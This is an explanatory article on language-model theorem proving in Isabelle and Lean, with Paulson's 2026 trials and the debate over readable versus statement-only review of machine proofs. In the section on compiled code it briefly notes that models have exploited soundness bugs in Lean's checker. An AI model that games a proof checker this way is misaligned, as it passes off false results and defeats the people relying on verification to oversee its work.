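  have c2: "even n"                   (* gap 2 *)
  show ?thesis using c1 c2 by (metis even_mult_iff)
qed
```

1. The program runs Sledgehammer on gap 1. It finds the library fact that n² is n × n and returns a short proof, which Isabelle accepts.
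2. The program runs Sledgehammer on gap 2. The claim is false when n is 3, so no proof exists and the time runs out.
3. The last line is valid reasoning, since n × (n + 1) would be even if n were. Isabelle still produces no theorem, because c2 has no proof. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* would give up on this outline and try another.
4. A system with a repair step sends the failed line and the error message back to the model. The model replaces the claim with `even n ∨ even (n + 1)`, which says that n or n + 1 is even.
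5. Sledgehammer closes the new gap. The last line still works, because a product is even if either factor is, and the proof is complete.

### Choosing lemmas

Thor left the choice of lemmas to Sledgehammer, which relies largely on hand-designed rules. In *Magnushammer*, Mikuła, Tworkowski and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to choose them instead. Jiang was one of the ten authors, but Li was not involved.

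The network turns the current goal and every available lemma into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Training pushes the vector of a goal towards those of the lemmas that its proof used. For a goal vector g and a lemma vector l, the program measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (g · l) / (|g| |l|)

The program typically has 30,000 to 50,000 lemmas to choose from and keeps the 1,024 closest. In a slower pass, it then processes each one together with the goal and reorders them. Finally, it tries Isabelle's tactics with the best lemma, the best two, the best four and so on, allowing two seconds for each attempt.

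Magnushammer proved 59.5% of the PISA problems in a single step, against 38.3% for Sledgehammer. When Mikuła and colleagues put it inside Thor in place of Sledgehammer, Thor's score rose from 57.0% to 71.0%. Sledgehammer had scored only 25.7% in the Thor experiments, so the set-up evidently makes a large difference, and small gaps between papers' scores mean little. *A Minimalist Proof Language for Neural Theorem Proving over Isabelle/HOL* (2025) raised the PISA record to 79.2%, with eight attempts per theorem, by having the model write in a simpler language than Isar.

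As of 2026, the miniF2F scores are only of historical interest. The best Lean systems were solving nearly all of the benchmark's problems by 2025, so it can no longer separate strong systems. Jiang, Welleck and their co-authors also published corrections to numerous errors in the benchmark, but ran their experiments on the original formal statements to keep the comparison with earlier work fair.

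### Two Isabelle systems in 2026

*Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (Hou, 2026) describes Isabellm, a theorem prover that runs on a 2021 laptop and can use any of several language models. Language models wrote all of its code. One part searches for a proof step by step, asking the model for a handful of commands at a time and keeping the proof states with the fewest goals left. If it makes no progress for several rounds, it raises the temperature, a setting that makes the model's proposals more varied. The other part asks the model for an Isar outline, fills the gaps by calling the step-by-step search, and tries to rewrite any block that fails.

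Hou's main example of a success is a lemma that Sledgehammer could not prove: if every number in a list of length k is multiplied by c, the product of the list is multiplied by cᵏ. The proof is by induction on the list. If the original list has product P and one more number, a, is added, the product after multiplying every number by c is (c × a) × (cᵏ × P), which equals cᵏ⁺¹ × (a × P). The provers behind Sledgehammer do not normally try induction, and here the model supplied it. The lemma is still a textbook exercise. Hou gives no score on PISA, miniF2F or any other test set, so it is hard to say how Isabellm compares even with Thor.

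The repair part rarely worked beyond trivial cases. Hou thinks repair is hard for current models because they must track the whole argument, the local goals and Isabelle's strict syntax at once. But Hou also reports that the models could not reliably program the repair procedure as designed, so faulty code may explain much of the failure. The agents that translated Munkres's topology textbook completed it after weeks of repairing Isabelle proofs, which makes it more likely that faulty code was the problem here.

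*Towards Automating Blockchain Consensus Verification with IsabeLLM* (Jones and Knottenbelt, 2026) presents a system with almost the same name and a more substantial result. IsabeLLM sends a file and an unproved lemma to a language model (here DeepSeek R1) and inserts the reply into the file. It runs Sledgehammer on each line that fails and returns the remaining errors to the model, for up to five rounds. If the model has cited a fact that does not exist, IsabeLLM deletes the citation and tries again.

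They applied it to the protocol Bitcoin's computers use to agree on a history of transactions. Several new blocks can extend the same old block, so the blocks form a tree, and the computers treat the longest chain in it as the correct one. The theorem is that any two longest chains begin with the same k blocks, so honest participants can disagree only about the most recent part. An earlier Isabelle proof by Jones and Marmsoler allowed at most two branches at each block. The new one allows any number, which makes the inductions harder.

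Jones and Knottenbelt ran IsabeLLM ten times on each of the 16 lemmas in the development, and 125 of the 160 attempts succeeded. It proved every lemma at least three times. It proved the final theorem every time, but that proof is only five lines long because it relies on the earlier lemmas. For the two lemmas that gave the most trouble, the model's outline was sound but Sledgehammer could not fill it in. IsabeLLM runs on the 2022 version of Isabelle, but the successful proofs of these two lemmas needed Sledgehammer from the 2025 version. Some runs also needed a person to fix the syntax.

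In the failed attempts, the model often got stuck on one step. It would return the same proof with that step slightly altered, and Sledgehammer would fail again, until the rounds ran out. The model did better when it broke the step into smaller claims.

People wrote the definitions and the statements of all 16 lemmas, so whether the theorem is faithful to Bitcoin depends on what they wrote. The theorem assumes that honest participants control most of the computing power and that everybody sees the same blocks. On a real network, blocks take time to spread, and the theorem does not cover the disagreements this delay causes. It also concerns a model of the protocol and does not establish whether Bitcoin's software follows that model.

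### Why most of the field chose Lean

Isabelle was a sensible choice in 2022. Jiang, Welleck and their co-authors said they used it because its collection of proofs was one of the largest, Isar suited their outlines, and no other proof assistant had automation as effective as Sledgehammer. But OpenAI and Meta were already training systems in Lean. Meta's HyperTree Proof Search had solved 41.0% of the miniF2F test problems in Lean, slightly more than *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* did in Isabelle.

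Several things probably led researchers to use Lean for later systems. Mathematicians were using it to develop a single shared library, Mathlib. Each dataset and tool that one laboratory built for Lean made the next laboratory's work easier. Mikuła and colleagues themselves planned to test Magnushammer in Lean, using LeanDojo, a toolkit with ready-made baselines. Isabelle's main advantage, Sledgehammer, also became less important as models improved. It added nine percentage points to the score of *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* because Codex could not reliably fill small gaps, but a stronger model can fill many of them without help.

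Work on Isabelle continued with fewer resources. When *Magnushammer* appeared in 2024, five of its ten authors already listed Google DeepMind, xAI or Mistral AI as their employer. Hou designed Isabellm to run on a laptop, and Jones and Knottenbelt used a free connection to DeepSeek that was slow and sometimes returned nothing. IsabeLLM controls Isabelle through a Scala library that tied it to an Isabelle version several years old.

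General-purpose coding agents have made the choice of proof assistant matter less. The agents that formalised Munkres used ordinary commercial models and followed a method close to *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, with repair added. A company can therefore put most of its effort into Lean and still sell a model that writes long Isabelle proofs.

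## Paulson's own trials, and why he wants checked proofs to be readable

When ALEXANDRIA ended in August 2023, Paulson wrote that its machine learning experiments showed "great promise" but were still research. He wrote that full formalisation was "still not really affordable" and advised mathematicians to formalise the doubtful parts of a proof and skip results they felt confident about. At a conference in Cambridge the following week, he called the advances in machine learning "dramatic".

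In his January seminar *Formalising Twenty-First Century Mathematics*, Paulson (2024) reported no trials of his own with language models. He said he wants formal proofs to be legible because they can yield insights, a reader who can follow a proof doesn't have to trust it, and people can maintain and reuse it. In July 2025 he tried DeepSeek on the header of one theorem and wrote that he would be surprised if it could port the proof.

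By the spring of 2026, a model was porting whole proofs for Paulson. In *AI and Isabelle*, a talk on 8 April, he told a workshop that people can now formalise mathematics interactively "much faster", though he gave no figure. He said the resulting proofs were "correct but messy" and that people should not trust them blindly.

### The 2026 trials

Paulson used a set of free tools by Hanno Becker and Dominic Mulligan of Amazon Web Services, which connect language models to Isabelle:

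- I/Q is a plugin for jEdit, Isabelle's standard editor. It lets a model edit proofs through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other programs. The model can work alone or together with a person.
- I/R runs Isabelle outside the editor, so that a model or a script can explore a development from the command line.
- Isabelle Assistant adds a prompt box and functions such as explaining a piece of Isabelle code.

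In his abstract for the *Workshop on AI and Theorem Provers in Mathematics* (2026), Paulson described two ways of working with a model, either keeping it "at our elbow" or giving it a massive job and going away for a week. His own trials were mostly interactive, and the model he discusses is Claude.

The easiest success was Urysohn's metrization theorem, which gives conditions under which a topological space has a notion of distance. Paulson pasted in the LaTeX, the source text mathematicians use to typeset their papers, a few lines at a time. The model also proved some elementary group theory from its general knowledge, with no source text.

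A Ramsey number was much harder. R(m, n) is the smallest number such that every graph with at least that many vertices contains a clique of m vertices, all joined to one another, or an anticlique of n vertices, none of them joined. Proving that R(3,6) = 18 takes two arguments. The first shows that every graph with 18 vertices contains a clique of 3 or an anticlique of 6, and the second produces a graph with 17 vertices that contains neither. Paulson did not try the second argument, because it requires reading a diagram and analysing it for cliques.

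The diagram matters because a general construction from his 2024 seminar gives a weaker bound. That construction has n rows of m vertices, with two vertices joined whenever they are in the same row. A clique has to stay within one row, so it has at most m vertices, and an anticlique can take only one vertex from each row, so it has at most n. This proves that R(m+1, n+1) is greater than m × n. With five rows of two vertices, it shows only that R(3,6) is greater than 10. Proving that R(3,6) is greater than 17 takes a cleverer graph. Once somebody has typed in that graph's edges, a computer can complete the proof by checking 680 sets of three vertices and 12,376 sets of six.

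Feuerbach's theorem states that the circle through the midpoints of a triangle's sides touches the triangle's inscribed circle and three other circles. Paulson ported the proof from HOL Light, John Harrison's proof assistant. The port was largely automatic, but the model needed hints, including printouts of HOL Light's proof states. The proof grew from 214 lines to nearly 1,500, which Paulson blamed on "verbose and needless calculations". He cut it to 900 lines, partly automatically.

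The first lemma suggests where some of the extra lines came from. It states that if the distance between the centres of two circles is the sum or the difference of their radii, then the circles are identical or meet at exactly one point. The HOL Light proof begins with a tactic that reduces the problem to the case where the first radius is no larger than the second, since swapping the circles leaves the claim unchanged. Without such a tactic, a port must prove the symmetry separately or go through both cases. Paulson found that Claude's proofs often ran to thousands of lines with duplicated or symmetrical arguments.

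The optional stopping theorem is about gamblers who choose when to quit. If a game never puts the player at a disadvantage, quitting later cannot lower the expected winnings, provided the number of rounds has a limit and the decision to quit depends only on what has happened so far. The version in Mathlib, Lean's library, also proves the converse, that any game with this property never puts the player at a disadvantage. Porting the theorem and two Mathlib entries it needed was fully automatic and took only hours. Paulson's verdict was "I have no idea whether it is correct".

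He presumably meant the statement and the definitions, since Isabelle can check the proof. Because the theorem goes in both directions, a complete proof would rule out two mistakes in the port. If the port had let gamblers see future rounds, the theorem would be false, because they could quit at the peak. If it had allowed only decisions fixed in advance, such as quitting after round five, the converse would be false. Somebody who knows probability theory still has to read the statement, because the proof would not reveal an added assumption that no game can meet.

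Paulson and the model worked together on the isoperimetric theorem, according to which a circle encloses more area than any other closed curve of the same length. A circle with perimeter 4, for example, has an area of about 1.27, compared with 1 for a square. The proof needs what he called "mountains of libraries". He cancelled the model's work when it went wrong, gave hints, did part of the job by hand and suggested ways to reorganise the proof.

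Paulson was impressed by how well Claude followed Isabelle's conventions. It chose natural names, wrote structured proofs in the usual style, and replaced n-dimensional real vectors with abstract Euclidean spaces, a conversion that had taken DeepSeek several prompts. He also had it read the HOL Light sources to find out exactly what one tactic did and then search Isabelle's sources for an equivalent.

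These are one expert's reports on tasks he chose himself. He doesn't report in his slides how many attempts failed, and nobody did the same tasks without a model for comparison. Paulson also built Isabelle, so he can tell when a model has gone wrong and can finish a proof by hand when it is "almost there". A newcomer might gain much less. Even so, the change since July 2025 is too large to explain by his choice of examples, because models were now doing for him what he had expected DeepSeek to fail at.

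### Why Paulson thinks a proof is different from compiled code

The trials left Paulson with what he called "heaps of machine-generated proofs". He thinks that people must inspect these proofs and make them readable, not just run them through the proof assistant. He rejects treating them like object code, the translation of a program that a compiler produces for the computer to run, which people have had no need to read since the 1950s. He gives four reasons.

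He first notes that a programming language is precise, whereas mathematical texts contain gaps and errors, so a model translating them has to decide what they mean. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up, and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns the worst case and doesn't establish how often a model will misread an ordinary paper.

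The Lean theorem still holds despite the mismatch, but checking whether the written argument works means comparing the two proofs, which is practical only if the formal one is readable. For someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, the source's imprecision is a reason to read the formal statement carefully, but not the proof.

Paulson also points out that assembler, the low-level language of compiled programs, is unreadable, while formal proofs don't have to be. This makes reading possible, but it doesn't establish that reading is worth the effort. The effort may be small in Isabelle, because Sledgehammer can often replace a run of tiny steps. An invented example, in which x and y are real numbers, shows the kind of clutter involved:

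```
have a: "(x + y) - y = x + (y - y)" by simp
have b: "y - y = 0" by simp
have c: "x + (y - y) = x + 0" using b by simp
have d: "x + 0 = x" by simp
have "(x + y) - y = x" using a c d by simp
```

The first four lines are unnecessary because Isabelle can prove the last claim directly with `by simp`. A person or a program can delete the steps before a claim, ask Sledgehammer to prove it without them, and keep the shorter version if that works.

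Paulson also worries that a model might exploit a soundness bug, as models have already done in Lean. Reading the proof could help, because a mathematician may notice a false intermediate claim in an Isar proof without knowing about the bug. But in a development of a million lines, nobody is likely to read as far as the false claim, and a second checker would be faster. Reading matters more as a safeguard against these bugs in Isabelle than in Lean, because Isabelle normally doesn't store a proof that a second checker could check.

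Finally, Paulson says that people "demand more from a proof" than a computer's approval. Others have said so more forcefully since OpenAI released its 722 papers in October 2026. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call the release an "industrial pollution" of mathematics. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem by reading it, criticising it, generalising it and using it in their own work. Unreadable proofs skip this process and use up the limited attention it depends on. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied them himself.

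DeMillo and Lipton regard automated proof-solving as a dead end, but Paulson wants to use it and clean up the output. His argument for cleaning it up is strongest when people value a proof for its ideas. It is weaker in software verification, where an engineer may need thousands of dull lemmas and has nothing to learn from most of them. Engineers do have to repair proofs when the software changes, so Paulson's 2024 point about maintenance still applies, though it will matter less if models can also do the repairs.

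### Reading only the statement

*Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on overseeing AI, takes the opposing view that people don't need to read a checked proof as long as they read its statement. It argues that review by reading will not keep up as models' arguments get harder for experts to follow, and that formalisation lets people concentrate on whether the formal statement is the theorem they meant.

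Kevin Buzzard's experience in the summer of 2026 supports this view. He described it in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), a July post on Xena. In May, ChatGPT had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete Lean proof, which a new model had written with his guidance. The model had produced 1.2 million lines in three weeks, while Mathlib had taken nine years to reach 2.3 million.

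A person spending five seconds on each line would need about forty weeks of full-time work to read Alexeev's proof. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is longer still. The figures in Udinmwen (2026), *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, work out to about 100,000 lines of Lean for each page of the original, partly because the Lean version also proves results that the original could cite. Paulson could tidy 1,500 lines of Feuerbach's theorem by hand, but nobody could do the same for these proofs.

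In July, a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page AI-written counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's in algebraic geometry. Buzzard refused to read it and asked for a Lean version, which arrived four hours later and was 1,076 lines long. He scanned the file for harmful commands, then checked that the statement was the right one and used only concepts from Mathlib, and that the proof compiled. In less than five minutes, he knew the counterexample was right.

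Some projects now organize their code so that people can do this. The repository *erdos-unit-distance-comparator* has a single file for readers to audit, which defines the count of unit distances and states the theorem. The tool comparator, which Anthropic's team also used on the Fermat proof, checks the rest.

The method depends on people being able to read the statement. Writing on Xena in November, Buzzard gave examples where this is hard. The Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom had a machine-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He considered the existence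 of a proof the best evidence that the definitions were right. He also noted that in around 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

OpenAI announced a proof that the Partition Principle does not imply the axiom of choice. Roughly, the principle is that a set cannot be split into more parts than it has elements. The set theorist Asaf Karagila is well known for his interest in the problem. In *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics*, Karagila (2026) called the preprint "unclear, muddled" and strangely structured. He skipped the Lean code because it was enormous and he knows little Lean. Some readers thought this disqualified his criticism, and he answered them two days later in a post called *Why I don't trust Lean code from AI*.

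The muddle in the preprint is no evidence against the theorem. A Lean expert could check the statement for Karagila, but that wouldn't tell him why the theorem holds. He knows the subject but not the formal language, so Paulson's remedy would help him only if he learned to read formal proofs. Set theorists in his position would get more from a well-written paper. By mid-November, most of the people Karagila had talked to were in no hurry to read OpenAI's papers.

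### Isabelle or Lean

Paulson ended his argument for readable proofs with "Which is why you should use Isabelle". Isar lets people nest one structured proof inside another, and Sledgehammer, he wrote, "can repair or simplify AI slop". Two weeks later, in *Why not just use Lean?*, he wrote that Claude's Isabelle proofs are legible "despite their often excessive detail", because a reader can see what is going on and look for ways to simplify the proof. He concedes that Lean could be legible too if its users took advantage of features it already has. He also says that people whose colleagues use Lean, or who need results from its libraries, should "of course" choose Lean.

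Some independent support for Paulson's view comes from Kaliszyk, whose group moved its topology project from Megalodon to Isabelle. Kaliszyk lists proof search and support for long structured proofs among Isabelle's advantages, but also found the automation unpredictable.

Paulson also considers Isabelle's lack of dependent types an advantage. A dependent type is a type that contains a value. For example, T(n) could be the type of lists with exactly n entries. Lean treats T(n+1) and T(1+n) as different types even though n+1 and 1+n are equal, because it compares types by unfolding definitions and doesn't search for a theorem that equates them. A user who has a list of one type and needs the other must convert it. In Isabelle, both lists have the same type, and their length is a separate fact that the user can rewrite with ordinary algebra.

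De Moura thinks dependent types make it practical to formalise abstract algebra and modern algebraic geometry. Without them, he argues, the formal versions need so much extra encoding that mathematicians can't recognise their own subject. Paulson's best counterexample is the Grothendieck scheme, a central object of algebraic geometry. Buzzard had challenged users of other proof assistants to define it, and ALEXANDRIA's team succeeded on the first attempt. Isabelle checked the development in just over a minute on a 2019 iMac. This shows such definitions don't require dependent types, but de Moura is more concerned with scale. Mathlib has over 200,000 theorems from more than 750 contributors, and nobody has built a library of modern algebraic geometry on that scale without dependent types.

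De Moura agrees with Paulson that strong automation and readability matter more now that models write proofs. However, he emphasizes readable definitions and statements, while Paulson wants the proof itself to be readable. De Moura still wants proofs to be compact and well structured, partly because such proofs make better training data.

Paulson has complained about stored proof objects, whose size he put at 4GB in the talk. Programmers who discussed the post online pointed out that Lean's kernel checks the proof of a theorem once and does not need it again, because later proofs use only the statement. Lean therefore doesn't have to keep an ever-growing proof in memory. Storing proofs still takes space, but that seems worthwhile because it allows independent checks.

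People on both sides of this dispute have ties to Amazon Web Services. Paulson worked on a verification project for the company, and Becker and Mulligan built their Isabelle tools there. De Moura is a vice president and distinguished scientist at the same company and chief architect of the organisation that develops Lean, according to Lorica (2026) in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*.

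Paulson and de Moura also disagree about whether the choice of proof assistant will matter much longer. De Moura says that AI makes it matter more, because a good system helps models as well as people. Paulson expects models to translate legible proofs easily from one proof assistant to another, so people can stop worrying about which one they use. His trials support this for Lean, since a model translated the proof of the optional stopping theorem in hours without help. Feuerbach's theorem was harder to translate because HOL Light proofs have less structure. Even after he cleaned it up, the Isabelle version was more than four times as long as the original.
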